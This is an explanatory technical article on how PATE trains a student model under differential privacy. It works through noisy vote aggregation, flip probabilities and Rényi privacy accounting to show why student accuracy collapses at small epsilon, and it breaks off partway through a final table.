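# How student accuracy falls as the privacy budget shrinks in PATE teacher-student training

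## How PATE trains a student, and what epsilon measures

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) is a method for training a classifier on sensitive records, such as medical histories or private photographs, and releasing it without exposing the records. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. Many models, called teachers, each train on a separate slice of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, PATE adds random noise to the vote counts, and a new model, called the student, learns from the winning labels. The data owner releases only the student. The privacy budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much the student can reveal about any one private record. A smaller epsilon requires noisier votes or fewer labels, and either tends to lower the student's accuracy.

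Publishing a model can expose its training data even if the data itself is kept secret, because training fits a model to its particular examples as well as to the pattern they share. Papernot and colleagues cite a 2015 attack in which Fredrikson and others recovered individual faces from an image classifier's training data by altering an input step by step to raise the classifier's output probabilities. A membership inference attack tries only to find out whether a given record was in the training set, but for a model trained on one clinic's patients, that alone may be the secret. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, attributes the success of membership attacks mainly to overfitting. Models also tend to memorise rare or unique classes, which makes people in small minorities the easiest targets, and large language models can repeat whole passages of their training text.

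PATE's guarantee covers both "black-box" attackers, who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and "white-box" attackers, who can inspect the model's internals. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) draws this distinction.

### From private records to a released student

The owner of N private records, each in one of m possible classes, splits them into n parts that do not overlap and trains one teacher on each part. The teachers can use any learning method. Papernot and colleagues used convolutional networks for images and random forests for census and hospital records, without having to change how either is trained. Splitting the records leaves each teacher with little data. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) divided about 65 million images among 5,000 teachers, so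 each teacher had 13,000.

Then comes the vote. The owner takes a public example x that has no label and collects one predicted class from every teacher. Write n_j(x) for the number of teachers that choose class j. With 250 teachers and a picture of a digit, the tally might be 215 votes for "7", 30 for "1" and 5 scattered over the other digits. The aggregation rule adds an independent random number to every count, including the zeros, and announces the class with the largest noisy count:

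label(x) = argmax over j of { n_j(x) + noise_j }

The counts stay secret, and so does the margin of victory. In the 2016 version the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, a rule known as LNMax. The 2018 version, GNMax, draws it from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, whose extreme values are much rarer. The 2016 experiments on images used a Laplace scale of 20 votes, which would almost never overturn a lead of 185. (One sentence in the 2016 paper has a large γ giving strong privacy. That is a slip: by the paper's own formulas a small γ means more noise and more privacy.)

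Each such request to the teachers is a query. After L answered queries, the student trains on L labelled examples, some of them mislabelled because of the noise or because most teachers were wrong. It can also use unlabelled public examples, an approach called semi-supervised learning. One student in the 2016 experiments had 9,000 images of handwritten digits, only 100 of them labelled, and learned from the rest what digits look like in general.

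The noisy ensemble could classify new inputs without a student, but each answer would reveal a little more about the private data. The owner would have to shut the service down after a limited number of queries or keep raising the noise until the answers were useless. The teachers are also trained without privacy protection, so anyone who obtained their parameters might extract training records from them.

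### What epsilon and delta allow

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure. Call the procedure M, and take two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The limit applies in both directions because D and D′ are interchangeable. In PATE, the output of M is the list of announced labels and anything later computed from it.

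*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives two plain interpretations of ε, ignoring δ. If a woman is deciding whether to let a hospital use her record, her decision can change the probability of any bad outcome she has in mind by a factor of at most e^ε. If an attacker already has a belief about whether her record is in the data, the output can shift the odds by at most the same factor, whatever else the attacker knows. The limits for three values of ε are as follows.

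| ε | Factor e^ε | Highest probability, with the record, of an outcome that has probability 1% without it | Highest confidence of an attacker who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The third column also helps show how well an attacker can detect whether a record is in the data. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes epsilon as a limit on the error rates of an attacker's test. An attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate will detect a record that is present at most 1.1% of the time at ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the definition alone rules out almost nothing. A real attack may detect far less than these limits allow.

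The second parameter, δ, is usually described as the probability that the epsilon limit fails. Mironov points out that a single pair (ε, δ) does not distinguish between two very different kinds of failure. The protection may weaken by degrees, with somewhat larger losses at smaller and smaller probabilities, or the procedure may expose the record completely with probability δ. The standard advice is to set δ far below 1/N, because a procedure that published each of N people's records in full with probability δ would expose about δN people on average. PATE experiments follow this advice loosely. For the 65 million images, Papernot and colleagues chose δ = 10⁻⁸ in 2018, which is only slightly below 1/N, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

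### Why one record moves at most two vote counts

To choose the noise, the owner has to know how much one record could change the quantity the noise is added to. This is hard to work out for a neural network trained on the whole dataset, since a single example can have a large effect on the finished model. PATE avoids the problem because each record belongs to only one slice of the data, so changing it affects only one teacher. The other n − 1 teachers train on the same data as before and vote the same way. The analysis by Papernot and colleagues allows for the affected teacher becoming a completely different classifier, but that teacher still has only one vote. If its vote moves from "1" to "7", the count for "1" falls by one, the count for "7" rises by one, and every other count stays the same.

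So the noise has to mask a change of one vote in each of at most two counts, whether there are ten teachers or 5,000. Without noise, one teacher switching sides in a 125-to-124 tally would reverse the announced label. The probability of announcing the new label would rise from 0 to 1, which no finite epsilon allows.

Assuming that one changed record can change a teacher arbitrarily is pessimistic, since one record among thousands rarely alters a model much. But because of this assumption, the same noise would also mask the replacement of every record in a slice. If an owner puts all of one patient's records into the same slice, the guarantee protects the patient as well as each separate record.

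The privacy loss is fixed once the teachers have answered the last query. The student depends only on the noisy labels, the public examples and some fresh randomness, and under differential privacy, further computation cannot increase the privacy loss unless it goes back to the private data. This property is called post-processing. Users can therefore submit any number of inputs to the student, or inspect its parameters, without increasing epsilon. Abadi and colleagues note that the owner can then discard the teachers, along with any private information they contain.

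That argument works only if the student's own inputs are not sensitive. The student trains on them directly and may memorise them, and PATE does not protect them. The method therefore needs unlabelled examples that are separate from the private records and are public, or at least harmless to expose. DP-SGD, the main alternative, adds noise during training and needs no such examples. Papernot and colleagues expected this requirement to be easy to meet, since public collections of text, images and even medical data exist.

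Three image datasets recur in the experiments, and in each the "public" examples are a held-out part of the same collection:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in ten classes, on which a model trained without privacy reaches about 99.2% accuracy.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): photographed digits from house fronts, also in ten classes, with a non-private accuracy of 92.8%.
- Glyph: 150 kinds of printed symbol drawn from more than 500,000 computer fonts, with very uneven class sizes, wrong labels on at least 10% of the images and a non-private accuracy of 82.2%.

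An owner with real medical records would seldom find public data that matched them so closely, so these experiments are kind to the student.

### Where the method comes from, and how costs add up

Splitting the data predates PATE. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011), the full draft of work first presented in 2007, describes a way to release results such as cluster centres, for which nobody knew how to calculate efficiently the noise a given dataset needed. The method runs the computation on many small random samples of the data, combines the results with a function whose output changes little when a few inputs change, and adds noise to the combined result. It works when a small sample gives nearly the same answer as the whole dataset. The technique is now called subsample-and-aggregate, and PATE applies it to classifiers, using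 a vote to combine their outputs.

The closest forerunner is *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016). In this method, many parties, such as phone users, each train a local classifier. These classifiers label public data, which is then used to train one global classifier. Hamm et al. added noise to the global classifier's parameters, and with majority-vote labels the noise had to be very large. If all the other votes are tied on every public example, one party that reverses its classifier reverses every label, and differential privacy must hold even in that case, however unlikely it is. To reduce the noise, they trained instead on the share of votes for each class. One party among M can change that share by only 1/M, so the noise shrinks by a factor of M. In a test with 1,000 simulated users, the global classifier trained on majority votes reached 79% accuracy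 without noise but was already useless at ε = 10. The version trained on vote shares reached only 76% without noise, but stayed better than the users' own classifiers down to about ε = 1. The privacy proof covered only linear classifiers with a well-behaved convex loss, so it does not apply to deep networks.

Hamm and colleagues also considered adding noise to the votes, but rejected the idea because the noise on each answer would have to grow in proportion to the number of queries. PATE does add noise to the votes. Since the labels are already private when they reach the student, the student can be any kind of model. Papernot and colleagues made this approach practical by asking for few labels and measuring the privacy loss from each one more exactly.

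The accounting rests on composition, the rule that privacy costs accumulate over queries. In its simplest form, t answers that are each ε-differentially private are together tε-differentially private, even if each query depends on the answers before it. This is safe but overstates the total, because it assumes that every answer turns out as revealing as it possibly could. Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov proposed, replaces the worst case with a kind of average. For a chosen order λ > 1 it sets a limit ρ on

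(1/(λ − 1)) · log E[(Pr[M(D) = x] / Pr[M(D′) = x])^λ],

where the average E runs over outputs x of M(D′). A larger λ gives more weight to rare, very revealing outputs, and as λ grows without limit the definition turns back into ordinary ε-differential privacy. At a fixed λ the values of ρ for successive queries simply add. At the end, a total of ρ converts into an epsilon of ρ + log(1/δ)/(λ − 1) at the chosen δ, and the owner can use whichever λ gives the smallest result. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) supplies computer-checked proofs of this conversion. RDP suits GNMax particularly well, because Gaussian noise satisfies no pure epsilon limit at all but has a simple RDP cost at every order.

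For a given dataset and target epsilon, the data owner sets three quantities: the noise on each vote count (σ for GNMax), the number of teachers n, and the number of labels L. More noise reduces the privacy loss from each label but makes the label more likely to be wrong. More teachers raise the vote counts relative to the noise but leave each teacher with only N/n records. More labels give the student more to learn from but add to the total privacy loss that epsilon must cover.

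## How noise in the vote produces wrong labels

The student can receive a wrong label because the teachers' most common answer is wrong or because the noise lifts another class above it. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, call the chance of the second event the flipping probability, written q below. When the teachers' top choice is correct, the student gets the right label with probability 1 − q. The vote gap divided by the noise scale determines q. Noise of about 2 votes is very unlikely to overturn a lead of 20 votes, but noise of 200 makes that lead almost irrelevant.

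### From the vote gap to the flip probability

The simplest case has two classes and n teachers who all agree. The counts are n and 0, and GNMax adds an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ to each. The empty class wins only if its draw exceeds the other class's draw by more than n. The difference between two such draws is also Gaussian, with standard deviation √2·σ, so

q = 1 − Φ(n / (√2·σ)),

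where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With 250 unanimous teachers, q is 0.5% at σ = 69, 10% at σ = 137 and 40% at σ = 680. Enough noise will overturn even a unanimous vote.

The same argument applies to a vote split between two classes, with the gap in vote counts replacing n. The gap equals g·n, where g is the relative gap, so q depends only on the ratio g·n/σ.

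With more than two classes, the leader has to stay ahead of every rival at once. The chance that at least one rival overtakes it is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Papernot and colleagues used this in 2018 to bound q for GNMax. If j* is the leading class,

q ≤ ½ · Σ over j ≠ j* of erfc((n_j* − n_j) / (2σ)).

The complementary error function, erfc, expresses a Gaussian tail probability. Each term of the sum, including its factor of ½, is the probability that noise flips a two-class vote from the winner to one rival. Tran and colleagues state their formula for any number of classes, but their proof covers only two. With more than two classes, the true q is larger than the formula gives.

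The bound for LNMax, which Papernot and colleagues proved in 2016, has the same structure. Measured in units of the noise scale 1/γ, the difference between two Laplace draws has density (1 + |x|)/(4e^|x|). Adding up the tail beyond the gap, and then summing over the rivals, gives

q ≤ Σ over j ≠ j* of (2 + γ(n_j* − n_j)) / (4·exp(γ(n_j* − n_j))).

A class tied with the leader contributes ½, the probability that noise puts it ahead. When the vote gap is large, each Laplace term shrinks roughly like e^(−gap/scale), while a Gaussian term shrinks roughly exponentially in the square of the gap.

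A smaller γ strengthens privacy but makes the labels less accurate, as Papernot, Abadi and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning with Privacy by Knowledge Aggregation and Transfer*, a workshop version of the 2016 paper. Both versions give the privacy loss per query as an epsilon of 0.05 when the Laplace noise has a scale of 20 votes (γ = 0.05). By the 2016 paper's theorem, the loss is 2γ, or 0.1, because one changed vote can lower one count and raise another. The paper's formulas for total privacy loss use 2γ, so the error does not affect the totals. An appendix on census and hospital records also describes Laplace noise "of scale 0.05", which must mean γ = 0.05, because noise of a twentieth of a vote would hide nothing.

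### A worked vote at four noise levels

Suppose 250 teachers vote on an example with ten possible classes. The correct class gets 170 votes, the runner-up gets 20, and the remaining eight classes split the other 60 about evenly, averaging 7.5 each. The correct class leads the runner-up by 150 votes, so g = 150/250 = 0.6, and it leads the other eight by an average of 162.5.

The exact chance of the right label takes one integral. Fix the leader's noise at z standard deviations. A rival that trails by d votes then stays behind with probability Φ(z + d/σ). The rivals' draws are independent, so the nine probabilities multiply, and averaging over z gives

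P(right label) = ∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + 150/σ) · Φ(z + 162.5/σ)⁸ dz,

where φ is the standard normal density. The four values of σ below are roughly what 100 labels require in the worst case at a total epsilon of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| σ | Gap to the runner-up, in units of σ | Upper bound on q from the erfc formula | Exact chance of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.3 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
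| 69 | 2.2 | 45% | 77% |
| 137 | 1.1 | over 100% | 40% |
| 680 | 0.22 | over 100% | 14% |

The erfc bound is nearly exact when flips are rare, but it is useless when they are common because its sum counts some flips more than once. If the leading class draws a large negative noise value, several other classes overtake it together, and the sum counts each of them as a separate flip.

Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point as σ rises from 0 to 35. At σ = 35, the difference between two noise draws has a standard deviation of about 49 votes, so the runner-up closes a gap of 150 votes only if that difference is about three standard deviations in its favor. Doubling σ to 70 lowers accuracy by another 22 points, and doubling it again to 140 lowers it by a further 37.

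The steep stretch begins when the largest of the nine rivals' Gaussian noise draws becomes comparable to the gap. That draw averages about 1.5σ, while the leader's own draw averages zero. With a gap of about 150 votes, the odds are therefore close to even near σ = 100, where the exact chance of the right label is 55%. Around that point, a moderate increase in σ changes many labels from usually right to usually wrong.

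After the steep section, the curve flattens towards 1/m. When the noise is much larger than every vote count, each of the m classes is about equally likely to win, however the teachers voted. With ten classes, the limit is 10%, so at σ = 680 the votes of 250 teachers add only about four percentage points to a random guess.

The teachers' votes vary across a real set of public examples, so the chance of a wrong label rises steeply at a different σ for each example. If the two leading classes are only 20 votes apart, the runner-up alone overtakes the leader about a third of the time at σ = 35, although the same noise almost never changes the result in the worked example. Moderate noise therefore produces wrong labels mostly on examples that already divide the teachers, and any group of people whose records tend to produce close votes will receive more of those labels.

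### Why more classes hurt

Each extra class adds another noisy vote count that could come out highest, even if no teacher voted for that class. The owner cannot leave out the classes with no votes, because the winning label would then reveal that at least one teacher had voted for it.

Even when the teachers vote unanimously, which makes the gap as wide as it can be, adding classes makes a wrong label more likely. With 250 teachers in agreement and σ = 137, the formula above gives the right label 90% of the time for two classes, 62% for ten and 22% for 150. Accuracy falls because the largest noise draw among the wrong classes grows with their number, averaging 1.5σ for nine and about 2.6σ for 149. The accuracy of random guessing also falls, from 50% with two classes to 10% with ten and 0.7% with 150. In practice, a task with many classes is usually also harder, which spreads the teachers'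 votes and narrows the gap.

The shape of the noise distribution matters more when there are more classes. A Laplace distribution produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian, and one of the 149 other classes is likely to get such a value. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give the same reason for preferring Gaussian noise when there are many classes.

When the top label leads a given rival by 4σ votes and the Laplace scale is also σ, the rival overtakes it with probability 2.7% under LNMax and 0.23% under GNMax, so Gaussian noise makes this error about 12 times less likely. The first figure comes from the Laplace formula and the second from the erfc bound in Papernot and colleagues' 2018 paper. For the same gap, that paper estimates about e⁻⁴ (1.8%) for LNMax and e⁻¹⁶ (about one in ten million) for GNMax, a ratio of more than 100,000. The GNMax estimate is much too small. The exponent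 of a Gaussian tail is half the square of the distance, so the probability that a single draw exceeds 4σ falls like e⁻⁸. The noise on the second count doubles the variance of the difference, which halves the exponent again, to 4. A small factor in front of the exponential lowers the probability further, to 0.23%.

A factor of 12 is still a great deal when there are many rivals. If every rival trails by 4σ, exact calculation gives these chances of the right label:

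| Classes | Laplace noise of scale σ | Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 98% |
| 150 | 32% | 89% |

Part of the difference arises because Laplace noise of scale σ has a standard deviation of 1.4σ, so it is larger than Gaussian noise of the same scale as well as differently shaped. Equal scales also do not guarantee equal privacy. Papernot and colleagues made a fairer comparison in the 2018 experiments on Glyph, a 150-class collection of printed symbols. They took the votes of 1,000 teachers, applied LNMax and GNMax at a range of noise scales, checked the resulting labels against the dataset's own, and calculated the total epsilon for 4,000 queries. At any given label accuracy, GNMax had the lower epsilon.

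### Is there a better shape than the Gaussian?

If lighter tails help, noise with lighter tails than a Gaussian might help more. Rinberg, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, using distributions with density proportional to exp(−|x|^β/σ). Setting β = 1 gives Laplace noise and β = 2 gives Gaussian noise. A larger β makes extreme draws rarer, but keeping the same privacy then requires a larger σ, which makes them more common.

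One experiment used the votes cast by the 250 teachers in the 2016 experiments on MNIST and SVHN, with 10,000 tallies for each dataset. It compared noise settings with equal (ε, δ) for 20 values of β between 1 and 4, repeating the draw 25 times on every tally. Average label accuracy was nearly flat from β = 1 to about 2.5 and fell slightly after that, so the choice between Laplace and Gaussian noise made little difference on these ten-class tasks.

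Rinberg and colleagues also simulated tallies of 1,000 votes with a controlled gap between the top two classes, and measured how often the noisy winner matched the true one (1 − q). The shape of the noise had little effect with two classes, where the best β was slightly below 2, and more effect with 25, where the best β was closer to 2. This fits the large advantage of Gaussian noise on Glyph's 150 classes and its small advantage on digits, although the two studies also measured privacy differently. The 2018 calculation assigned a lower privacy loss when the teachers strongly agreed, and the 2025 one did not. An owner who already uses Gaussian noise has little to gain from changing its shape, and needs wider vote gaps to get more accurate labels at the same σ.

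### How much noise real ensembles tolerate

In the first test of label accuracy under noise, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained ensembles of 10, 100 and 250 teachers on MNIST and on SVHN, added Laplace noise to their votes on the test images, and compared the winning labels with the true ones. They varied γ from 0.01 to 1, so the noise scale ranged from 100 votes down to one. The paper calls γ the epsilon per query, but by its own theorem the epsilon per query is actually 2γ. Only the larger ensembles stayed accurate when the noise was heavy.

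With ten teachers, the gap between the top two labels is at most ten votes, which is half of a noise scale of 20. Even if all ten agree, LNMax at that scale outputs their label only 16% of the time when there are ten classes. The figure rises to 93% for 100 unanimous teachers and to above 99.9% for 250.

Actual votes are not unanimous, and the measured accuracies are lower. At a noise scale of 20, the ensembles of 250 teachers labelled 93.18% of MNIST images and 87.79% of SVHN images correctly. Single teachers in those ensembles averaged 83.86% and 83.18%, so the noisy vote was still more accurate than a typical teacher without noise. Almost 7% of the MNIST labels were wrong. Most of these errors must come from images on which the teachers were closely divided or their top choice was already wrong, because the Laplace bound on the flip probability for a vote like the worked example is below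 0.8% at this scale.

Tran and colleagues found that ensemble size has the same effect with Gaussian noise. In their experiments on credit-card records, where the teachers often disagreed, the average flip probability fell as the number of teachers grew.

### From wrong labels to a worse student

Flipped labels harm the student in proportion to how often they occur, at least for simple models. Tran and colleagues proved this for students with a convex loss, two classes and a penalty on large parameters. For logistic regression with penalty strength r and L labelled examples, let θ be the parameters learned from the noisy labels and θ* those learned from the same votes without noise. Then

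E‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ (1/(rL)) · Σ over examples x of q(x)·‖x‖.

The right-hand side is the average flip probability, weighted by the size of each input and divided by r. Raising r pulls the noisy student closer to the noiseless one, but too strong a penalty lowers the accuracy of both. The proof does not extend to deep networks, and the upper bound does not give the amount of accuracy a student loses for a given shift in the parameters.

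A student can also be more accurate than its labels, because noise scatters the errors over several wrong classes and the right label can still be the most common. In the worked vote at σ = 137, the right label comes up 40% of the time and each wrong one only about 7%, so a student that saw many similar examples could still learn their correct label. Papernot and colleagues saw a milder case in 2016, when an MNIST student trained on 100 labels from the 93%-accurate noisy vote reached 98.00% accuracy. They credited its use of unlabelled images, and warned that the technique may work less well on data such as medical records, whose categories are less distinct in the inputs. At σ = 680, the right label comes up 14% of the time and each wrong one nearly 10%, so a student would need far more labels to tell them apart, and each additional label uses more of the privacy budget.

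## Why a small total epsilon forces so much noise

Under the RDP accounting introduced earlier, the noise levels in the worked vote (35, 69, 137 and 680 votes) correspond to total epsilons of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively for 100 labels.

### From one answer to the total

Suppose changing one record shifts a vote count by one, and the count has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The Rényi divergence of order λ between the noisy counts before and after the change is then λ/(2σ²). A teacher that switches its vote shifts two counts, which doubles the divergence. The Rényi privacy bound for one GNMax answer is therefore λ/σ² at every order λ, as Papernot and colleagues proved in 2018. This bound does not depend on the number of classes or teachers.

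L answers cost L times as much, and the conversion to epsilon adds a term that depends on δ:

ε = Lλ/σ² + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

The owner is free to pick λ. A large λ makes the first term big and a small λ makes the second term big. Write a for L/σ². Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1 + √(ln(1/δ)/a), and putting that back into the formula gives

ε = a + 2√(a · ln(1/δ)).

Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, proved this formula for any procedure with an RDP bound of aλ at every order λ. In their analysis, the privacy loss of an output, which is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two datasets, behaves roughly like a Gaussian variable with mean a and variance 2a. The first term of ε is that mean, and the second is a safety margin that keeps the probability that the loss exceeds ε below δ. For 100 labels at σ = 69, the mean is about 0.02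 and the standard deviation about 0.2, so nearly all of the ε of 1 is safety margin.

Solving for the noise gives

σ = √L · (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) + √ln(1/δ)) / ε,

which for small ε is close to

σ ≈ 2√(L · ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Halving epsilon therefore doubles the noise, and so does quadrupling the number of labels. Delta matters much less because it enters through the square root of a logarithm. Tightening it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ raises σ by only about a quarter.

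The noise would be much larger if it grew with L instead of the square root of L. If the owner used LNMax and added up the epsilons of the separate answers, the Laplace scale would have to be 2L/ε. For 100 labels, that is 200 votes at ε = 1 and 2,000 votes at ε = 0.1.

### What each budget buys

The table applies the exact formula with δ = 10⁻⁵. The second and third columns show what happens if the owner keeps 100 labels and accepts more noise. The accuracies are for the vote in the worked example, where the right class leads by 150 votes. The last column shows what happens if the owner instead keeps the noise at its ε = 2 level and asks for fewer labels.

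| Total ε | σ needed for 100 labels | Chance that each label is right | Labels affordable if σ stays at 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 99.5% | 100 |
| 1 | 69 | 77% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 137 | 40% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 680 | 14% | 0 |

The noise grows almost exactly in proportion to 1/ε, so accuracy in the worked vote falls most steeply between ε = 2 and ε = 0.5, where it drops by almost 60 points. Raising ε from 2 to 8 would reduce the noise to 10 votes but improve label accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

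### How much of the noise is pessimism

These figures come from worst-case accounting, which assigns every answer the same privacy loss, however strongly the teachers agree. (A later section covers how agreement reduces this loss.) The accounting is also cautious because its bound, λ/σ², would cover publishing all the noisy vote counts, while PATE publishes only the winning class. In *On the Privacy of Selection Mechanisms with Gaussian Noise*, Lebensold, Precup and Balle (2024) analysed the release of the winner directly, for counts with a known minimum and maximum, and found tighter bounds when the privacy requirement is strict and data is scarce.

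Some of the looseness comes from the last step, the conversion from RDP. Lebensold and colleagues point to a formula that Balle and Wang published in 2018, which calculates (ε, δ) for Gaussian noise directly. Since L Gaussian answers together have the same privacy loss as a single answer with less noise, the formula applies to all L answers together. For 100 labels, it lowers the required σ from 69 to 53 at ε = 1, and from 680 to 435 at ε = 0.1. In the worked vote, this raises the chance of a right label from 77% to 91% at ε = 1, but only from 14% to 17% at ε = 0.1.

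Rinberg and colleagues tracked the whole curve of δ against ε numerically, so a loose conversion cannot explain why other noise shapes did no better than the Gaussian.

The worst-case totals for the first PATE experiments show how quickly the cost builds up even at moderate noise. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues calculated them for LNMax with γ = 0.05, using a standard composition theorem:

ε = 4Lγ² + 2γ√(2L · ln(1/δ)).

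The total epsilon for the 100 MNIST labels at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 1.0 + 4.8 = 5.8. For the 1,000 SVHN labels at δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 10 + 16.6 = 26.6, which the paper gives as about 26. An epsilon of 26 allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of more than 100 billion, so it provides no useful privacy guarantee.

Part of that total again comes from the accounting method. Under Bun and Steinke's rules, each of the two changed counts adds γ²/2 to a, so L answers give a = Lγ². This lowers the totals to 3.6 for MNIST and 14.3 for SVHN. The paper reports still lower values, 2.04 and 8.19, because its analysis accounts for how strongly the teachers agreed.

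The 2018 Glyph experiments used far more labels and had wider vote gaps, and their worst-case total epsilons were no better. Papernot and colleagues reported totals of 8.42 and 10.14 for two students, at δ = 10⁻⁸. The GNMax formula gives a similar figure, about 10, for 10,762 labels at σ = 100.

### Buying fewer labels instead

If σ stays fixed, the small-ε formula turns into a limit on the number of labels:

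L ≈ σ²ε² / (4 · ln(1/δ)).

The number of labels falls with the square of epsilon. Going from ε = 2 to ε = 0.1 divides epsilon by 20 and the number of labels by almost 400. With σ = 35 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows 0.27 of a label, so the owner gets none. To get one label, the owner has to raise σ to 68.

A student cannot learn ten classes from so few labels. If it is trained on labels from only k of the ten classes, it cannot match the remaining classes to their labels, so with equal class sizes and no other information its accuracy is limited to about k/10 plus some correct guesses. Unlabelled images help it sort the inputs into groups but not name them. Even if it sorted every image perfectly into ten groups, it would need correct labels from nine different classes to name them all. Nine images picked at random all come from different classes less than once in 250 tries.

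Experiments with correct labels show how accuracy falls when fewer labels are available. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) developed the semi-supervised method that the first PATE students used on images. They trained it on MNIST with small sets of correctly labelled images, divided equally among the ten digits, and left the rest of the training images unlabelled. They tested it on 10,000 images and averaged the results over ten random choices of labelled images.

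| Correct labels | Test images misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 93 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 221 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1,677 | 16.8% |

Halving the labels from 200 to 100 made almost no difference, but at 20 labels, two per digit, the error rate was 18 times as high as at 100. The results also became erratic, with a standard deviation of 452 images between runs. On SVHN, which is harder, the error rate was 18.4% with 500 correct labels, compared with 8.1% with 1,000.

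*Semi-Supervised Learning with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) compares a related semi-supervised method with an ordinary network trained only on the labelled images. With 25 MNIST labels, the ordinary network reached 75.0% accuracy and the semi-supervised one 80.2%. With 1,000 labels, they reached 96.5% and 96.4%. Unlabelled data therefore helps most when labels are scarce, but it made up for only a small part of the accuracy lost by having fewer labels.

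### How a student averages out wrong labels

When the privacy budget is too small for accurate labels, a student can still learn surprisingly well from inaccurate ones if there are enough of them. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 MNIST images after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. The test error was 1.01% with all the labels correct, 2.29% with half of them wrong, and 8.23% with 80% of them wrong. When they corrupted the labels further, the error rate eventually rose sharply.

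Even when 80% of the labels are wrong, the right label is still the most common one for each digit because the errors are scattered. A network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) suggest that the adjustments from random labels roughly cancel out within a batch, while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, they found that larger batches made a network more resistant to wrong labels.

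The cancelling requires many examples, and the number rises steeply as the labels get closer to chance. Rolnick and colleagues mixed correctly labelled MNIST images with randomly labelled ones and measured how many a convolutional network needed to reach 90% accuracy. With 10 random labels for every correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in total), and with 50 it needed 10,000 (510,000 in total).

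The worked vote at σ = 680 gives about 21 random labels for every correct one, a ratio between those of these two mixtures. A student trained in the same way would therefore need more than 22,000 labels, and obtaining even 22,000 at that noise level would raise ε from 0.1 to 1.5.

Guan and colleagues give a way to estimate how many correct labels a noisy set is worth. They measure how much information a label carries about the true class. If a label is right with probability p and the errors are spread evenly over the other m − 1 classes, the information, in natural-log units called nats, is

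I = ln m + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(m − 1)).

With m classes, a label that is always right carries ln m nats of information, which is 2.3 nats for ten classes. A label that is right only 20% of the time carries 0.044 nats, about a fiftieth as much. By this measure, 60,000 such labels contain as much information as about 1,148 correct ones. In the experiment, about 1,000 correct labels were enough to match them.

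By the formula, 100 labels from the worked vote are equivalent to about 98 correct labels at ε = 2, 55 at ε = 1, 14 at ε = 0.5 and 0.4 at ε = 0.1. On MNIST, judging by the results of Salimans and colleagues, 55 correct labels would be enough to train a good student, but 14 would not. These estimates are rough and probably too high, because Guan and colleagues checked the exchange rate on tens of thousands of labels, and a student with only 100 has much less chance to average out the errors.

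Averaging also fails when most errors fall on the same wrong class. Rolnick and colleagues made one wrong class more common than the others, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. The network performed well as long as the right class was slightly more likely than the most common wrong one, and failed when the two were about equally likely. The Gaussian noise in PATE spreads most of its errors across the wrong classes, though in close votes it tends to produce the runner-up, while the teachers' own mistakes are not spread out at all. If most teachers mistake a certain style of "1" for a "7", most such images will be labelled "7" and the student will learn the mistake.

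Training methods designed for wrong labels can recover some of the lost accuracy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels*, labelled the same number of SVHN images, 3,000, at two noise levels. An ordinary PATE student reached 91.7% accuracy at ε = 4.93 but only 80.5% at ε = 3.96. (These epsilons take agreement among the teachers into account, so they are not comparable with the worst-case figures above.)

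The alternative, PATE++, trains two networks side by side. Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones, so each network selects the examples whose labels best fit its current predictions and passes them to the other for training. PATE++ also discards the labels that seem most likely to be wrong, keeps those images as unlabelled data, and trains again. It reached 93.7% accuracy at the larger epsilon and 91.5% at the smaller one, without using more of the privacy budget. The method relies on first finding a pattern among the correct labels, so it helps little when labels are close to random.

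### Why no mix of noise and labels rescues ε = 0.1

The owner can also choose something in between, with moderate noise and a moderate number of labels. Here are four ways of spending ε = 0.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, again with the worked vote:

| Labels | σ | Chance that each label is right | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 78% | 0.6 |
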